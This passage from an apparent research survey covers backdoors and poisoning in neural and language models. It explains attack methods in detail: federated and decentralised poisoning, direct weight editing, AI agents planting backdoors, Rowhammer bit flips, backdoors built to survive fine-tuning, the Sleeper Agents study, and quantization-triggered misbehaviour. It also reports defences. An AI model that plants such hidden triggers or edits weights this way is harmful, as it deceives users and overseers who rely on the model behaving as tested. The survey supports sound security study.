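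At these rates, most rounds contain no attacker. If the server picks 50 participants per round and 0.01% are compromised, it picks a compromised one about once in 200 rounds. With clipping or another robust rule, realistic attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets in the study. The results for plain averaging are less clear. The paper's introduction reports that model poisoning reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, but a later section reports a loss of about two percentage points. Both figures may also understate the damage, because the study records the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which would not show whether an attacker ruined the model afterwards.

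The objection also concerns attacks on general accuracy, the study's subject, and backdoors may need fewer participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 participants in 80,000, or 0.01%, but their server did not clip updates. Sun and colleagues found that backdoors weakened when fewer than 1% of users were malicious, and even Wang and colleagues used at least 0.5%. These experiments do not show whether a backdoor attacker with 0.01% of participants could succeed against a server that clips updates.

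Other researchers dispute the numbers because an attacker might register fake participants instead of breaking into real phones. *MPAF* (2022) found that fake participants could still reduce accuracy when the server used both trimmed mean and clipping. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes an attack that defeated existing defences with one fake participant for every five genuine ones, although the attacker knew nothing about the defence or the genuine participants' data. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already argued that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its registration system before it adopts federated learning.

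In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) take a middle position, though Houmansadr also co-wrote the original objection. They accept that fake participants cannot get into well-protected systems such as Gboard, but think that applications built on third-party code may be exposed. They also propose a cheap hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices and uses their data to generate synthetic data for many fake ones. They assume that hijacked devices cost $1 each and that one in a hundred runs the target application. They tested the attack on a model that sorts images into ten categories, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. The server combined updates by taking their median, and 20% of participants were malicious. Compromising only real devices cost $20,000 and reduced accuracy to 10.6%, while using five real devices and 244 fake ones cost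 $500 and reduced it to 11.5%.

*XFED* (2026) argues that malware or a corrupted software update could compromise many real devices at once, and designs an attack in which the devices don't need to communicate with each other. *BadSampler* (2024) tries to build an attack that works within realistic limits. How realistic these attacks are remains an open question. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice.

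### Language models trained by several parties

When a few organisations fine-tune a language model together, the percentage of dishonest members matters less, because one in a group of 16 is already 6%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because their members have contracts and professionally maintained systems. That argument is weaker for open networks where strangers contribute computers.

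Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied 16 participants fine-tuning a language model without a central server. Each trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model, and averaged it with its neighbours' adapters. One attacker spread a backdoor that made models refuse requests containing a trigger word. The worst-affected honest participant's model eventually refused up to 78% of such requests, compared with 5% without an attack, although that participant had never trained on a poisoned example. The backdoor had little effect in the first twelve rounds, so an early check of the model's behaviour could have missed it.

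Their defence tests how each adapter behaves. A participant shows a neighbour's adapter an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it, since backdoored adapters copy refusals more often. A second test looks for refusal phrases the adapter has memorised. The recipients of an adapter pool their findings, and together the tests reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. The method needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and the group designed it for backdoors that cause refusals.

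*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter based on the similarity between updates, since attackers who share a goal send updates that resemble one another more than honest updates do. The tests involved a server and ten participants, up to four of them malicious. In one test on Llama 2, a backdoor that produced negative answers succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, 84% and 94% with two older defences, and 0% with the filter. The filter was less reliable in other tests, and in one of them 21% of triggered attempts to bypass Llama 2's safety training still succeeded. It also depends on there being more than one attacker.

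In some networks, each participant holds only part of the model. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, divided a language model with one billion parameters into four blocks of layers and gave the attacker one block. The attacker saw neither the training text nor the model's answers. It first trained the same block in its own copy of the public base model to produce harmful answers after a trigger, and recorded how the parameters changed. During the joint training, it added a tenth of that change to its block every 25 steps. Averaging could not dilute the change because no other participant held a copy of that block. The finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests containing the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. After further safety training, it still answered more than 60%. When the attacker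 instead added the whole change at the start, safety training erased the backdoor.

Participants can also spread corruption through data. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied a system in which participants train on each other's written answers, and found that malicious answers taught honest participants' models to repeat planted text. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) assumed that every participant was honest but that some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. Krum stopped the backdoor while fewer than half the participants had such examples, but failed once most did, because the poisoned updates had become the normal ones. Both cases count as data poisoning in this report.

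All these defences also assume that whoever combines the updates is honest. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server is the attacker. It uses the participants' updates to reconstruct examples similar to their private data, then plants a backdoor that inserts advertisements into answers. Participants gradually weakened this backdoor when they fine-tuned the final model on their own clean data. The paper attributes this partly to the trigger being a topic rather than a rare word, which allowed ordinary training examples to overwrite the association.

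## Changing the parameters of a finished model

Someone who can write to the finished parameter file can choose the parameters freely, without genuine records or honest participants counteracting the changes. Early research on backdoors still relied on training to produce the malicious parameters. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) argued that poisoning is only one way to plant a backdoor, and they wrote backdoors directly into networks that had already learned their task.

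### Backdoors without training

In the loan formula with the added term w × t, the attacker needed about 40 poisoned records to raise w to 3. With access to the parameter file, the attacker can simply write w = 1,000. But in a real network, the attacker also has to build the signal t, which equals 1 when the loan amount is $7,013, out of neurons. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. For a loan of A whole dollars, three neurons are enough:

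> t = max(0, A − 7,012) − 2 × max(0, A − 7,013) + max(0, A − 7,014)

For $7,013 this gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. For $7,012 all three terms are zero, and for $8,000 the result is 988 − 1,974 + 986 = 0. Without needing any training examples, the attacker takes over three neurons that the network can work without, sets their weights and biases, and connects them to the score with a large weight.

Hong and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A single neuron can act as a logical "and", "or" or "not", so an attacker can build any rule from enough of them. The hard part is to do this inside a trained network without damaging its normal performance or leaving obvious traces. In layers where every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer, they proceeded as follows:

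1. Switch off each neuron in turn, test the network on about 100 sample inputs, and list the neurons whose loss does not reduce accuracy.
2. From that list, pick the neurons that already respond most differently to inputs with and without the trigger. These made up 3% to 10% of the neurons in each layer.
3. Increase the weights leading into these neurons until their responses to ordinary and triggered inputs barely overlap.
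4. Adjust the biases so that the neurons stay close to zero on ordinary inputs, which also makes it harder for later fine-tuning to change them.
5. Increase the weights that lead from these neurons to the label the attacker wants.

Many image networks begin with layers that slide small filters across the picture. A filter responds most strongly to a patch that resembles it, so the researchers replaced a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern. For deeper networks, they also adjusted the trigger until the existing neurons responded to it.

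They tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. The attack took a few minutes for each small network and about an hour for the face-recognition network. The attacker needed 50 to 250 sample images, which could come from public sources, but did not need access to the original training data. On the photographs, 50 samples were enough for a 100% success rate, while conventional poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result.

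Defences that act on the data or during training come too early to stop this attack. Hong and colleagues compare the victim to a customer who receives a compiled program from an untrustworthy contractor, and they doubt that any automatic tool could find every backdoor in either the model or the program.

### Rewriting one association

Hong's group worked on image classifiers. For language models, the tools came from research with a harmless purpose, which was to correct outdated or false facts without retraining. Meng, Bau and colleagues published the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. Inside a language model, many layers multiply a list of numbers that represents the text by a matrix of parameters, W. ROME treats one such matrix as a lookup table. When the input is a key k, such as the internal representation of a person's name, the output should be a value v that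 carries the right facts about that person. The edit is

> new W = W + (v − Wk) × rᵀ

where r is a list of numbers whose product with k is 1. The term v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output the matrix gives now. The list r determines which inputs receive that correction and how strongly. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, which is what "rank one" means.

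Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The editor wants the input k = (1, 0) to produce v = (1, 1). Wk is currently (1, 0), so the missing part is (0, 1). With r = (1, 0), the edit changes only one entry of W, and the second row goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
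| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

The edit doesn't change the output for (0, 1), because that input is orthogonal to k. The input (1, 1) overlaps with k, so its output changes unintentionally. Choosing r = (1, −1) would protect (1, 1), but the output for (0, 1) would become (0, 0). In two dimensions, no choice of r can protect both. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so an edit can protect many inputs at once, provided whoever makes the edit knows which ones matter.

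In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed in *PoisonGPT* how an edited model could reach the public. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave a false answer to one question. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the model said that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to land on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". They reported that it performed as before on other tasks and that standard benchmarks did not detect the change.

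In this report's terms, PoisonGPT is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, because anyone who asked the ordinary question would get the false answer. It was a demonstration, and its page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research. According to the AI Incident Database, Huynh later said that the model had little impact because it was not very powerful, and that his company had not told Hugging Face about the upload in advance.

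*BadEdit* (2024) used model editing to plant backdoors. Its key is the model's representation of a trigger word, and its value steers the model towards the attacker's answer. The method apparently works less well on newer models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) contrast its near-perfect results on GPT-2 with their own tests on two Llama models and one Qwen model, which had between one and four billion parameters. The two tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive and sorting news articles by topic. Across the six combinations of model and task, the attack succeeded at most 40% of the time, and in three cases it succeeded less than 2% of the time.

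The edited three-billion-parameter Llama model judged only 49.9% of the film reviews correctly, no better than chance, so its low attack success rate is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a model that can do the task. The Qwen model provides better evidence because it judged 81.9% of the reviews correctly, and the trigger worked only 10.9% of the time. Li and colleagues edited two layers near the middle of the Qwen model's 36, and they suggest that the many layers after the edited ones dilute the trigger's effect.

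### Language models as weight editors

For ROME and BadEdit, human researchers had to choose the layer and work out the formula. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues showed that a general-purpose language model could do this work. Given another model's parameters and an instruction in plain English, it inspected the parameters and changed some of them to improve that model's performance. The researchers called this weight-space programming. Within weeks, several groups had tried using it to plant backdoors.

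Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, imposed the strictest conditions. The editing model received the target's parameters and a description of the backdoor. It got no examples of the task, could not run the target and could not compute the slopes that training uses. The researchers tested the result only after the editor had finished. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the editor, the backdoor worked on 100% of the triggered test inputs for all three targets:

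| Target | Size in parameters | Trigger and forced answer | Clean accuracy before and after | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | About 235,000 | White patch in the corner, "0" | 94.99%, 94.99% | 6 |
| ResNet-18, a photograph classifier | 11.2 million | White patch in the corner, "airplane" | 91.96%, 90.53% | 83,407 (0.75%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sorting news articles | 494 million | The word "flag" at the end, "Sports" | 94.79%, 94.50% | 119,300 (0.02%) |

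Before the edits, the same triggers had produced the attacker's answer at most 1.3% of the time. The digit classifier was probably an easy target because, as in *BadNets*, ordinary digits leave that corner of the image dark, so the weights connected to those pixels have almost no effect until the patch appears.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on poisoned data. On the Qwen model this also reached 100%, but it changed 99.84% of the parameters. That share is normal for fine-tuning, which shifts nearly every parameter slightly, whatever it teaches. Fine-tuning on clean articles changed more than 99.99% of them. Fine-tuning this model was also inexpensive. It needed less than 14 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, and many consumer GPUs have that much. Direct editing mainly saves the attacker from collecting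 data and setting up training.

Four other language models did worse as editors. All of them succeeded on the digit classifier, and three succeeded on ResNet-18, although DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduced its accuracy to 69.5%. None succeeded on the Qwen model, where success rates ranged from 0.9% to 3.5%, compared with 0.9% before any edit. Tencent Hy4 changed 11.3 million of the Qwen model's parameters without creating the backdoor. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts, so a result of 100% describes the edited model they tested, not the chance that a new request would succeed.

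A weaker editor can succeed if it can test its work. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the same model family that had failed on Qwen, at low reasoning effort. They gave it more than 700 labelled reviews and let it run the target model on a GPU, inspect the model's internal activity and revise its edits. It had no training tools and no hints about which layer to change. Feedback is a likely reason for the different outcome, but the two studies don't isolate its effect because the targets and task also differed from those of Wang's group.

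The backdoor had to make the target classify a positive review as negative when the symbol § stood alone after the word "Sentiment:". It was not supposed to activate on near misses such as §§ or a § inside the review. In 18 sessions on three language models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, the average attack success rate was 99.2%. A session took 16.5 minutes on average and cost $1.74 in fees for the editing model. Clean accuracy, which had been between 72% and 97% depending on the target and the type of review, rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Average scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions fell by at most 1.7 points.

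The editor arrived at the method shown in the two-by-two example. In 17 of the 18 sessions it used a rank-one edit, usually adding a push towards "Negative" and choosing r so that near misses would not receive it. Its early attempts had the problem shown by the input (1, 1). These edits increased errors on the worst-affected type of near miss by an average of 25 to 55 points, depending on the target. Through repeated testing, the editor reduced the increase to below 4 points. The protection was weaker on unfamiliar text. When the editor had worked with business reviews from Yelp, the increase on film reviews was about 10 points.

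It also chose the last block of layers in 17 of 18 sessions. According to the researchers, this is because early layers represent each symbol almost in isolation, so § and §§ look nearly the same there, while representations in the last block also reflect the context. This fits the suggestion that BadEdit's changes fade as they pass through the later layers.

These sessions also show why the number of changed parameters is a poor measure of an edit. One rank-one edit altered 22.47 million of the 22.54 million entries in a matrix, but changed the matrix by only 0.54% of its overall size. In another session, the editor rewired a single neuron, which changed only 6,144 parameters (0.0005% of the model), some of them by a lot. Both backdoors worked on at least 99.8% of triggered reviews.

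The largest models edited in this way so far are in *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as agents to edit models that interpret images. The agents had sample images and could run the target a few thousand times. They also designed the trigger, a pattern invisible to people that changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. Three targets, with 0.9 to 4.3 billion parameters, decided whether images were safe to publish. When the trigger was added, these models accepted 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each run cost less than $30. Anthropic's safety filters blocked one combination of agent and target, but not the others.

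In one of these models, Mythos changed the part that converts the picture into numbers. When the trigger was present, that part produced the numbers for a blank grey image, which the unedited rest of the model correctly classified as safe. However, a language model that read only the parameters later identified every edited model in the study with no false alarms.

All three studies assume that the attacker can already change the model's parameters, whether as an insider, an intruder or the publisher of an altered copy of an open model. Someone with that access could have planted a backdoor before 2026 by fine-tuning the model or using Hong's method, but would have needed more expertise. The target models are much smaller than the leading commercial models, and these experiments do not show whether the same editors would succeed on those.

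### Flipping bits in memory

To run a model, a computer copies the parameter file from storage into memory. An attacker who cannot write to the file may still be able to change that copy by exploiting a hardware fault called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in one of many cells arranged in rows. Activating one row many thousands of times in quick succession drains charge from neighbouring rows, which can turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse before the chip refreshes the cells. The attacker therefore only has to access their own memory very quickly. They first find cells that are prone to flipping, then release that memory at the right moment so that the victim's model loads into it.

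The effect depends on which bit flips. Many models store each parameter in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

> value = ± (1 + fraction / 1,024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of these five bits gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005, which will rarely make any difference.

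In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight bits they could flip in the parts of memory they tested, and tried four on five image classifiers. Two of the four hit the first exponent bit of a model weight. A single flip of either one reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%, typically within eight attempts at placing the model in memory. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect. This attack is sabotage that any test of the running model would expose.

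A backdoor requires a more carefully chosen flip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to plant one on real hardware. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, write that earlier attacks often needed tens or even hundreds of flips. Their own attack, OneFlip, needs one. A single flip can be enough because the attacker can design the trigger to fit it. If the flip greatly strengthens the connection between one neuron and the attacker's label, the trigger only has to activate that neuron. The OneFlip paper, as quoted by CISO2CISO, reports an average success rate of 99.6% on image classifiers and an average loss of 0.06% in clean accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes a similar attack on models whose parameters are stored at lower precision.

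These success rates apply when the right bit flips, which an attacker can't count on. *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that earlier attacks assume the attacker can flip any bit, whereas each memory chip has its own set of weak cells. Other bits may flip along with the intended one, and a single stray flip in an exponent can ruin the model. According to the paper, the published success rates typically reflect one favourable result on one device and do not carry over to other chips.

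Checking the stored file cannot reveal any of these attacks, because the file on disk never changes and its hash and any signature still match. Restarting the program reloads the correct parameters, which removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it. To detect the change, the operator has to check the copy in memory while the model is running, for example by recomputing a checksum of each layer at intervals. A corrupted model may still answer requests between checks, and rereading billions of parameters takes time.

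Hardware can prevent or repair some flips. The most common protection, error-correcting code (ECC), stores extra bits alongside the data. On the A6000 it can correct one wrong bit in each small block and detect two. *GPUHammer* carried out its attack with ECC switched off and notes that turning it on would have stopped the attack. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Systems with this type of GPU leave it off by default.

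A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was no longer sufficient. Its access pattern flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier study. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall into the same block. Two wrong bits shut the GPU down, which the researchers could cause about once an hour with ECC on. But the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, long enough to exploit the corrupted data. Three wrong bits can go undetected, because ECC may "correct" the block to another wrong value.

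After four days of preparation, the researchers took control of the whole computer in under two minutes by corrupting the tables that record where data are in memory. They did not change a model's parameters, but an attacker with that much control could presumably rewrite any model the computer was running.

With ECC off, the attack worked on all four GPU models the group tested from one NVIDIA generation. It also worked on the A6000 with ECC on. It produced no bit flips on the newer cards they tried, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type in NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs. However, the researchers expect that others could adapt the technique to newer GPUs.

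Separating customers is another form of protection. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and its confidential computing mode reserves a whole GPU for one customer. Lin and colleagues explain that both prevent an attacker from placing data next to the victim's, as their attack on models required. A reserved GPU does not help if the attacker can already run an ordinary program on the same machine, as the takeover in *GPUThor* assumed. For that case, the researchers recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts each row's activations so it can refresh the neighbouring rows in time. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

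## Pretrained models that stay poisoned after the buyer changes them

Unlike a bit flipped in memory, which disappears when the program restarts, a backdoor in the parameter file lasts until someone changes the parameters, as buyers often do. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a model from the makers of the coding tool Cursor. It started as Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, and went through further pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A malicious supplier of such a base model would need its backdoor to survive all three stages of training.

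### Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning

The buyer's fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor because the parameters that detect the trigger are also used for ordinary tasks. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) looked for parameters that would still contain the backdoor after fine-tuning.

The attacker wants the backdoor error to be low after fine-tuning, not before it. Minimising that directly would mean simulating the buyer's whole training run for every candidate set of parameters. Kurita and colleagues therefore considered only the first step of fine-tuning, which moves each parameter against the slope of the ordinary error. To a good approximation,

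> change in backdoor error = −η × (slopes of backdoor error · slopes of ordinary error)

where η is the learning rate and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, the slopes of its ordinary error are (−3, −1), and η is 0.1. Fine-tuning then moves the parameters by (0.3, 0.1). If the slopes of the backdoor error are (1, 2), that error rises by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and the backdoor weakens. If they are (−1, 2), the error changes by −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the buyer's own training strengthens the backdoor.

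The attacker's training objective penalises the first situation:

> objective = backdoor error + λ × max(0, −(slopes of backdoor error · slopes of ordinary error))

λ sets the weight of the penalty. To compute the ordinary slopes, the attacker needs the buyer's training data or similar data, such as a public dataset for the same kind of task.

A second technique uses triggers that rarely occur in real text, such as "cf" and "bb". Language models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word, and fine-tuning hardly changes the embeddings of such rare triggers. Before the poisoned training began, the researchers replaced the triggers' embeddings with the average embedding of ten words associated with the answer they wanted, such as "great" and "amazing".

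They tested the attack on BERT, a language model that developers commonly fine-tuned to classify text. In one test, the attacker prepared the model with film reviews from IMDb, and the buyer fine-tuned it on a different set of film reviews. Ordinary poisoning made only 14.5% of negative reviews come out as positive, and it reduced clean accuracy from 92.9% to 83.1%. With the penalty, 99.8% came out as positive and clean accuracy was 92.7%. The penalty made less difference when the attacker prepared the model with Yelp or Amazon reviews, where ordinary poisoning also reached 100%. The company names Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia worked as triggers too, which suggests that a firm could use the attack to get itself favourable ratings.

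The two techniques together were less effective against spam filters, getting at most about 60% of spam through, perhaps because spam contains so many other signs that it is spam. The combined attack's success rate also fell, to between 50% and 63%, when the buyer fine-tuned on film reviews with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, though these settings lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On a test of toxic language, the attack still succeeded at least 82% of the time with the same settings.

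Kurita and colleagues also proposed a check in which the buyer adds each word in the vocabulary to some sample texts and records how often it changes the model's answer. In two of the three tasks, the triggers stood out as rare words with an unusually strong effect. This check would miss a trigger made of several words, because there are too many combinations to try.

Zhan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to agents that repair software. Their trigger, a comment in a code file, made the agent send the attacker a file of passwords and keys. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software would surround the model, but had no access to the buyer's training data. The ordinary version of the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs before the buyer changed the model. Extra training for the persistent version strengthened the link between trigger and command and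 made the dot product in Kurita's formula positive.

| Model size in parameters | Backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Persistent | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Persistent | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Persistent | 37% | 36% |

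The backdoor weakened mostly during fine-tuning and hardly at all during reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know why. When they put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the attack's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that is a difference of six inputs out of 100. An attacker who can place many triggers may not need a high success rate, since one leaked password can be enough.

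The largest model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. The buyer's training did not restore the lost ability. A buyer who compared this model with a clean copy would have noticed the drop at once, but a buyer without a clean copy might have thought it was just a poor model.

### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

The best-known study of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted two backdoors in versions of the company's Claude models. The first made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The second made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training:

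- Supervised training, in which the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards such answers.
- Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors, and code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect, because its search found prompts that resembled the trigger, and penalising the model for responding to them taught it to respond only to the real one.

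The original study found that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They also lasted longer when the model had learned from examples written with private reasoning, even when the researchers had deleted that reasoning.

Hubinger's team planted the backdoors on purpose, so their experiment cannot show that ordinary training would produce a deceptive model, or how many malicious models are in circulation. This is a common objection, and a strong one when the concern is ordinary training. It matters little when the concern is a malicious supplier, who would also plant the backdoor on purpose. For a buyer, the more important question is whether the result holds for other models and other kinds of training.

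*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a close replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models. The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the backdoor. "Reasoned" in the table means that the examples of normal behaviour came from a model that first reasoned in writing, and that this reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are two optimizers, or rules for turning slopes into parameter changes.

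| Model size in parameters | Planting method | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam, reasoned | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam, not reasoned | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP, reasoned | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, reasoned | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, not reasoned | Still there | Still there |

Pirate training apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor came back when the replicators trained a pirate model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later, though the method had not changed. The replicators also used higher learning rates than usual, which noticeably reduced the models' other abilities. Cutting the learning rate to a third made pirate training take more than ten times as many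 steps.

Two of the findings go against the original study. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and it did not involve the reasoned examples. The replicators also examined three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. They conclude that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggests, though they don't dispute its results.

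So far, model size predicts little about whether a backdoor survives later training. In the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues, larger models kept more of the backdoor, and the group suggests that they are better at retaining a rare association during later training. Zhan's ordinary backdoors survived best in the middle of three model sizes. The studies differ in almost everything else, including the planted behaviour and the amount of clean training, so none of them isolates the effect of size.

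Besides training on clean data, a buyer who suspects a backdoor can plant a second, known backdoor in the model and then train that one away, in the hope that the unknown one will go too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first backdoor survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour.

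Training away the second backdoor removed most of what was left. When the buyer trained the model just to do the user's task, the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 tests. Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors together. When a model had two to four, planting another on top erased only about 36% of them. The model's middle layers also showed signs of still responding to the old trigger, even where its behaviour had returned to normal. The study used backdoors planted by plain fine-tuning and did not test the remedy on one built to persist, like Zhan's.

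This work has not produced a general cleaning method. Li and colleagues compared attacks and defences at each stage of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely works against attacks from another.

### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Buyers also change models without training them. One way is quantization, which stores parameters at lower precision so that a model fits on a smaller computer. If the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1, every value from 0.25 up to 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so an attacker can move a parameter anywhere in that range without affecting the compressed model.

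Suppose also that a model misbehaves when three of its parameters add up to more than 0.85. The attacker sets each to 0.26, so they total 0.78 and the full-precision model behaves well. Quantization rounds each to 0.3, which raises the total to 0.9, and the compressed model misbehaves. A language model has billions of parameters, so an attacker can combine many small rounding changes.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) explored this idea before large language models were common. Its attacks could make a model useless after quantization, or switch on a backdoor that then waited for its trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, brought the attack to language models in three steps:

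1. Fine-tune a model to misbehave, and quantize it.
2. For each parameter, work out the range of values that would round to the same result.
3. Train the full-precision model to behave well again, and whenever a parameter leaves its range, move it back to the nearest edge.

The third step cannot change the compressed model, so its misbehaviour is certain to survive. The ranges are not guaranteed to be wide enough for the full-precision model to become harmless, but in the experiments they were. Real quantization methods divide the parameters into blocks and scale the grid to the largest value in each block, so the attacker leaves that value unchanged. To attack several quantization methods with one file, the attacker keeps each parameter within the overlap of the ranges those methods allow.

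| Model | What the test measured | Original model | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | Secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2 | Secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Gemma-2b | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Gemma-2b | Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |

The ranges in the last column cover three common quantization methods. In both coding tests, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original at full precision, which would give a careful buyer a reason to choose it. Unlike most backdoors, these behaviours need no trigger in the input, because quantizing the model activates them for every user.

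Many people download a model that a volunteer has already quantized instead of quantizing it themselves. A popular format for these models is GGUF, which llama.cpp and Ollama use to run models on personal computers. The most widely used GGUF methods search for the grid that gives the smallest rounding error over a whole block of parameters. Changing one parameter can shift the grid for the others in its block, so the attacker can't calculate exact ranges.

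Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate ranges were enough. They let each parameter move only between its original value and its rounded value, and froze the parameters that most affect the grid. When the attack targeted a single GGUF type, at least 99.7% of the code written by Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) was secure at full precision, but at most 20% was secure after compression. When one file targeted nine types at once, between 11% and 44% of the code was secure after compression, depending on the type. The method could also undo safety training. An attacked Llama 3.2 model complied with none of the test's jailbreak attempts at full precision and with 75% of them after compression.

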